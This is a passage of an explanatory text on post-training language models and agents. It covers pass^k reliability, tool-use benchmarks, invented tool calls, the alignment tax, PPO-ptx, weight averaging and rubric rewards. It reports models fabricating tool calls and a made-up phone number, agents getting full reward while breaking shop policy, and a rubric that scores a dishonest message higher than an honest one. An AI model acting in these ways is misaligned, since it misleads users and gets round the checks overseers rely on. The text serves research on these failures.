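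Yao, Shinn and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If an agent completes a task in 8 of 10 trials, its estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those trials include a success. Only 70 of the 210 possible sets of four are all successes, so its estimated pass^4 is 33%.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shopping tasks when given one try, but only about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor at others.

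Pass^k shows a benefit of training that pass@k doesn't. If training raises an agent's chance of success on a task from 80% to 95%, pass@8 hardly changes, but pass^8 rises from 17% to 66%. That difference matters to an airline, which can't let an agent try a booking eight times and keep the best result.

Current tests are harder than the original τ-bench. When Sierra launched τ³-Bench, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Even with exactly the documents it needed, it completed only about 40%, so finding information was only part of the difficulty. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. These scores are average success rates, and Sierra found that some models with lower scores were much more consistent across repeated trials.

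Scores vary widely from test to test. The current version of BFCL gives 40% of its weight to web search and memory tasks and 30% to multi-turn tasks. The top score on LLM Reference's *BFCL* page in October 2026 was 77.5. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which has 1,000 tasks using real tool servers, Claude Opus 4.5 led in early 2026 with 62.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

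### Invented tool calls

Training that improves tool use can also make a model call tools that it doesn't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that require one of 296 tools. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response in both cases was to admit that it couldn't do the task. A language model judged whether the response instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

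Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on tool-use tasks with GRPO, once with written reasoning before each call and once without. The first two columns show the percentage of responses with an invented or misused tool. The last column shows the model's reward on held-out tasks of the kind used in training.

| Training | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
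| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Invented tool calls also became more common when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. The tool-trained model followed instructions almost as well as before, with its IFEval score falling from 62.4 to 59.8. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given only reduced the rate of invented calls from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tools.

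Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model trained without it also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the model trained with reasoning, so the increase might depend partly on how much training changed the model. The test itself may also encourage models to invent tools, because the requests in the version without tools name a specific tool, which could suggest that it exists.

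Qian and colleagues' results offer some support for a link between reasoning and the use of irrelevant tools. When they added a reward for longer reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ignored irrelevant tools in 4.5% of cases, down from 56.4%. But the share fell only from 84.9% to 71.2% for a 3-billion-parameter version, and it rose slightly for a Llama model.

Yin and colleagues built DPO preference pairs that favoured admitting a tool was missing over inventing one. Other pairs favoured a correct call over an evasive refusal, to keep the model from becoming passive. DPO greatly reduced invented calls but also lowered the task reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between reliability and capability with no known resolution, and argues for training models to decline when they aren't confident enough.

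Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the trade-off depends on the training data. They altered recorded sessions so that the model sometimes lacked a tool or a piece of information. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The rates of invented calls come from Yin and colleagues' test.

| Training | BFCL multi-turn tasks | Invented calls, no tool | Invented calls, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
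| None | 45.5 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| GRPO on the original sessions | 47.2 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO on the altered sessions | 51.9 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
| Full StateAlign method | 55.2 | 56.1 | 25.0 |

With the original sessions, tool use improved but invented calls increased, as Yin and colleagues would predict. With the altered sessions, the same algorithm and an all-or-nothing reward improved tool use and reduced invented calls. A model can hardly learn to decline if declining is never the right answer in training. Rates of invented calls are still high, but they depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Yin and colleagues measured 5.4% for Qwen3-8B without tools and with reasoning on, while Lu and colleagues measured 59.8%.

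Commercial models have also improved in both areas. On OpenAI's internal test of misleading claims about a model's own capabilities, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its AutomationBench score was more than double Sol's. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the training led to these improvements.

### Where preferences still matter

An agent can leave the database in the correct final state and still behave badly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward in τ-bench even if it returns an item without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. A program could check for a confirmation, but someone still has to decide which actions need one.

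Whether an agent should ask before acting depends on what users care about. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which of two flights a passenger wants, and booking the wrong one would cost $200 to undo. Acting without asking has an expected cost of $10, so the agent should ask unless the passenger would pay more than that to avoid the interruption. If the airline allows free cancellation, the question is probably a nuisance. Raters can provide evidence of what users prefer by comparing agents that ask with agents that act, provided the raters know the consequences of each action.

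Clarifying a request is partly a matter of correctness, so a reward computed by a program can train some of it. After training with ToolRL's rule-based reward, a small Qwen model that lacked a film's name and date asked for them instead of buying a ticket. But a model can recognize that information is missing and still not ask for it. When Lu and colleagues removed a required value from the conversation, Qwen3-8B noted its absence in 95% of its responses but asked for it in only 65%. In one case, it decided in its reasoning to ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with a made-up one.

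Preferences can help most with questions that a model might be able to skip by making a sensible assumption, because a database check can't show whether it asks too many of them. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context, asking when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for the user before consequential decisions.

Checking whether an agent reports failures honestly also requires a judge who reads its messages. τ-bench checks them only for required pieces of text, such as a refund amount, so an agent could include the right number and still misdescribe what it did. A rater could compare the messages with the log of tool calls. If the log contains a payment error and no later booking, the rater can reject a message confirming the trip without knowing anything about airlines.

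## Losses on other tasks and how training signals are combined

An agent that must book the right flight and report honestly what it did needs more than one training signal. Training on one signal can lower a model's scores on tasks that depend on another. Researchers call this drop an alignment tax when it comes from training a model to behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues worry that a large alignment tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

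### Three causes of a lower score

Training can make a model forget a skill by changing parameters that the skill depends on. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and both start at 0. The model does mathematics well only if a stays at 0, and raters like its answers best when a and b add up to 2. Training on preferences alone moves both parameters equally and ends with a = 1 and b = 1, which makes the model worse at mathematics. Training on both tasks at once would have avoided this loss by finding a = 0 and b = 2, which satisfies both requirements.

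A second cause is a real conflict between rewards. If preferences needed a to equal 1, no setting would satisfy both requirements and the developer would have to compromise. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured a conflict between two sets of preferences at Anthropic. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense because a model that has learned to reward compliance will also prefer the reply that helps someone plan a bank robbery.

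Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons removed most of the conflict between them, probably because the reward model could learn which requests call for help and which for refusal. Larger reward models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce the performance of large reward models, so preferences about different skills don't always conflict.

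The third cause is a change in the form of an answer. Reading tests often use the F1 score, which rewards word overlap with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second", the score is 60%, even though the answer is right. A model that has learned to write full sentences will therefore lose points on such a test without having lost any skill.

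### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues found losses on four public tests. SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, and DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a description. The fourth test is French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

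| | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, examples in the prompt | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
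| Translation, examples in the prompt | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Translation, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Format probably explains part of these losses. The scoring program cut each answer off at the first line break, so a model that wrote "Here is the translation:" on its own line would get almost no credit. The SQuADv2 prompt specifies the exact words "Not in background" for questions that the passage can't answer, so a model that replied "The passage doesn't say" would score zero.

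Examples in the prompt show the expected format, so they should remove most of a loss caused by format alone. On SQuADv2, they reduced the loss only from 20.6 points to 17.8. Scores also fell on HellaSwag, which is scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the model doesn't write an answer. Format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the causes separately, which they could have done by having people judge whether the low-scoring answers were correct.

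The SFT model, which was not trained on preferences, scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, so imitating demonstrations was apparently enough to lose most of the 14 points. This comparison is approximate because reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and with some pretraining text mixed in. Some other scores rose. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, the model trained without pretraining text scored 71.1% with examples, compared with GPT-3's 61.4%.

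### Why pretraining text helped more than a stronger penalty

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective and called the result PPO-ptx. Training maximizes

average over the model's answers of [r(x, y) − β × log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))] + γ × average over pretraining text of log p(text)

InstructGPT's training objective has two parts. The first is the reward for answer y to prompt x, minus a KL penalty weighted by β. The second, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. InstructGPT was trained with β set to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. It used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning prompts, which doubled the training time.

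They also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference for the penalty gave similar results.

The likely reason is that the KL penalty only compares the two models on answers to customers' prompts, which seldom involve translation or questions about a passage. In the two-parameter example, the penalty would depend only on the sum of a and b. If it had the same weight as the preferences, training would end with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which would lose half of the progress on preferences and still damage mathematics. A term that measures mathematics directly would push a back to 0 and let b rise to 2. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of language than the customers'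 prompts, so it can protect skills that those prompts don't exercise.

Mixing in pretraining text reversed only some of the losses. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and DROP, and on SQuADv2 when the prompt had no examples. The extra term also made it somewhat less truthful on TruthfulQA. The recovery doesn't show what caused the original losses, because practice on web text could preserve both a model's skills and its habit of continuing in the format of the prompt.

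### Larger models lost less

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. They averaged accuracy on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. After RLHF, small models scored worse, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. GPT-4's exam average, also measured with examples in the prompt, barely changed after RLHF, which fits this pattern.

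The difference between the two prompts suggests that RLHF mainly helped the large models understand what a question was asking, since a few examples gave the base model much the same benefit. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on recalling facts.

RLHF had a similar effect on programming. Bai and colleagues started with models already trained on Python code and applied RLHF using conversations that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, small models got worse and large ones improved. After RLHF, the 52-billion-parameter model solved more problems at every number of tries allowed, up to 100, which goes against the idea that RLHF always narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The gains were modest, and a base model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple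 of code examples.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT model with the large losses had 175 billion parameters. The tests also differed, since Bai and colleagues' set left out translation and both reading tests. Their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better than the small ones. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had similarly found that milder interventions helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance.

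### Averaging the weights

A developer can also reduce the alignment tax after training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on Anthropic's preference data. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

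They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters and restricting which changes training could make. All of them reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. The best compromise came from averaging each parameter's values before and after RLHF:

new value = (1 − α) × value before + α × value after

For example, if a parameter went from 0.50 to 0.80, α = 0.2 gives 0.56. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

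In the two-parameter example, averaging could only improve one requirement at the expense of the other. Lin and colleagues think it does better in real models because the layers nearest the input do work that many tasks share, such as representing words. Two versions of these layers may rely on different features, and the average can use both. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the input layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

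Lin and colleagues then used different ratios for different layers. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

Replaying pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does, did worse than averaging in two of the three kinds of test. The experiments replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, or about 0.01% of the pretraining set. OpenAI used a higher ratio of pretraining text to preference data and much larger models for InstructGPT, so the result doesn't show that averaging would have worked better there.

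### Preferred answers and benchmark scores

Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledged the tax in the original model card for Qwen1.5, writing that DPO led to "improvements in human preference evaluation but degradation in benchmark evaluation". The team promised to fix both problems soon, then deleted the sentence and the promise without explanation. Lambert dates the note to 2023, but Qwen announced the Qwen1.5 models in February 2024.

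The note gives no scores, so we can't tell whether the models had forgotten something or had only changed how they answered. Lambert reports that developers saw the same pattern in several early experiments, and that too much preference training can severely damage a model's mathematics and coding. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, is a counterexample. Training with a reward model and PPO moved it up ten places on Arena. Its answers also got longer, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped the raters.

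Training aimed at benchmarks can cause the opposite problem. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing, which InstructGPT's training data covered.

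### Gains and losses at each stage

Open pipelines let researchers see when a score changes. Olmo 3 shows that a model can lose ability before it learns from any preferences. Ettinger and colleagues trained its base model in three stages, first on general text, then on a mixture richer in mathematics, code and science, and finally with long documents added so that the model could handle longer inputs. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter version.

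| After training on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| Richer mixture | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Mathematics scores fell by 8.3 points in the last stage, even though about two thirds of its text was short material from the previous stage. In early experiments, Ettinger and colleagues found that the average score on ordinary tests fell by 2.5 points when long documents made up 66% of the text, and by 0.8 when they made up 34%. Losing some of one skill while learning another is therefore a general risk of training in stages, and mixing in earlier data helps here, as it did for InstructGPT.

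After pretraining, Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the same order as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues report consistent gains across all three stages. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Preference training can therefore prepare a model to learn from checkable rewards, at least when the preference pairs are built to teach reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the final stage of OLMo 2's training raised benchmark scores along with the training reward.

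Training stages differ in their data as well as their algorithms. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million written-out solutions during SFT and about 200,000 preference pairs during DPO. The Instruct version's SFT data added examples of function calls, so its training in tool use began before the preference stage. Its 260,000 preference pairs included multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by a GPT model. A gain after DPO can therefore reflect new kinds of prompts as well as the preferences themselves.

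### Training in sequence or together

Developers disagree about when to train on preferences. OLMo 2 7B went through DPO before training on checkable rewards, while Apertus 1.5 8B, another model in *Represented but misread*, went through reinforcement learning before DPO. A later stage starts from a better model but can undo some of what an earlier stage taught.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a report by the Korean company NAVER Cloud, describes a model whose reasoning got slightly worse after RLHF. The developers had already trained it with SFT, then with checkable rewards for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and then to keep its reasoning within a requested length. They mention that the developers of Qwen3 saw a similar pattern.

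Their solution was to train on both rewards together. Each batch mixed prompts that had checkable answers with prompts whose replies were scored by a reward model, and the same algorithm, GRPO, handled both. The reward model scored only the final reply, so the model could reason in whatever way produced a good one. The developers report that this preserved the gains from both kinds of training and simplified the pipeline, but they don't give figures for how much performance was originally lost or how much was recovered.

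Interleaving probably works for the same reason as PPO-ptx. If an update for preferences makes the model worse at mathematics, training on the mathematics problems in the same batch or the next one corrects this before the damage builds up. This can prevent forgetting, but it can't remove the conflict when the two rewards are highest for different answers to the same prompt.

The two rewards also needed different KL penalties. For checkable rewards, the developers removed the penalty because it limited exploration and required extra compute. For RLHF, they used a fairly strong penalty of 0.1 to keep training stable. This makes sense because a reward model's errors grow as the language model moves away from its starting point, while a program that compares final numbers is harder to exploit.

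HyperCLOVA X THINK found that a model taken from late in SFT explored less during reinforcement learning. The SFT checkpoint with the best scores may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Adding rewards for the same answer

When two rewards apply to the same answer, developers have to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a correct but plain answer scores 1 for correctness and 0 for style, while a wrong but polished one scores 0 and 1.5. If the developer adds the rewards with equal weight, the wrong answer scores half a point higher, and at β = 1 training multiplies its odds against the correct one by 1.65. Doubling the weight on correctness reverses the result. The break-even weight is 1.5, but a developer can't calculate it in advance without knowing how many points the reward model gives for polish.

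A stricter method gives no credit unless the answer meets an essential condition, as in the medical reward that required support for every claim. This prevents a polished style from making up for a false statement, but a model that rarely meets the condition gets little guidance on how to improve.

### Rubric-based rewards

Many requests have no single correct answer but do have requirements that a developer can list. A rubric-based reward scores an answer against such a list. Suppose a user asks for a message declining a meeting, and the rubric has four criteria:

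| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives no false reason | 4 |
| Clearly declines | 3 |
| Suggests another time | 2 |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 1 |

A program can count the words, and a language model can judge the rest. A short, clear message that suggests another time but invents a family emergency scores 6 out of 10. A short, honest message that is vague and suggests no other time scores 5. The dishonest message therefore scores higher, even though honesty is worth the most points. Giving dishonest messages no points at all would fix this.

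OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards for GPT-4 were an early method similar to rubric-based rewards. A rubric makes it easier than a single preference score does to see why an answer earned its reward and to correct a faulty criterion. But the reward doesn't cover anything the rubric leaves out, and the judge can make the same mistakes as any other reward model. Writing good criteria for thousands of different requests also takes expertise, or another model whose criteria someone has to check.

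Comparisons remain useful when nobody can write the list. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to be most useful for judgments that come easily to people but are hard to write down as rules. For example, a reader can often tell which of two stories is funnier without being able to explain why. Bai and colleagues didn't expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest, even though it improved their models' scores on TruthfulQA.

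### Recipes from 2026

Some recent pipelines combine all these signals by dividing the work between stages or models. K2-Horizon merges several separately trained experts, a method related to Lin and colleagues' averaging of earlier and later versions of one model. Its developers still needed to do more SFT after the merger.

Rufus-Air's developers ran the training stages one after another and relied on carefully chosen RLHF prompts to protect other skills, while Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat and mathematics together. Nobody has compared these approaches on the same base model with the same data and computing budget, so it isn't clear which causes the smallest losses on other tasks.
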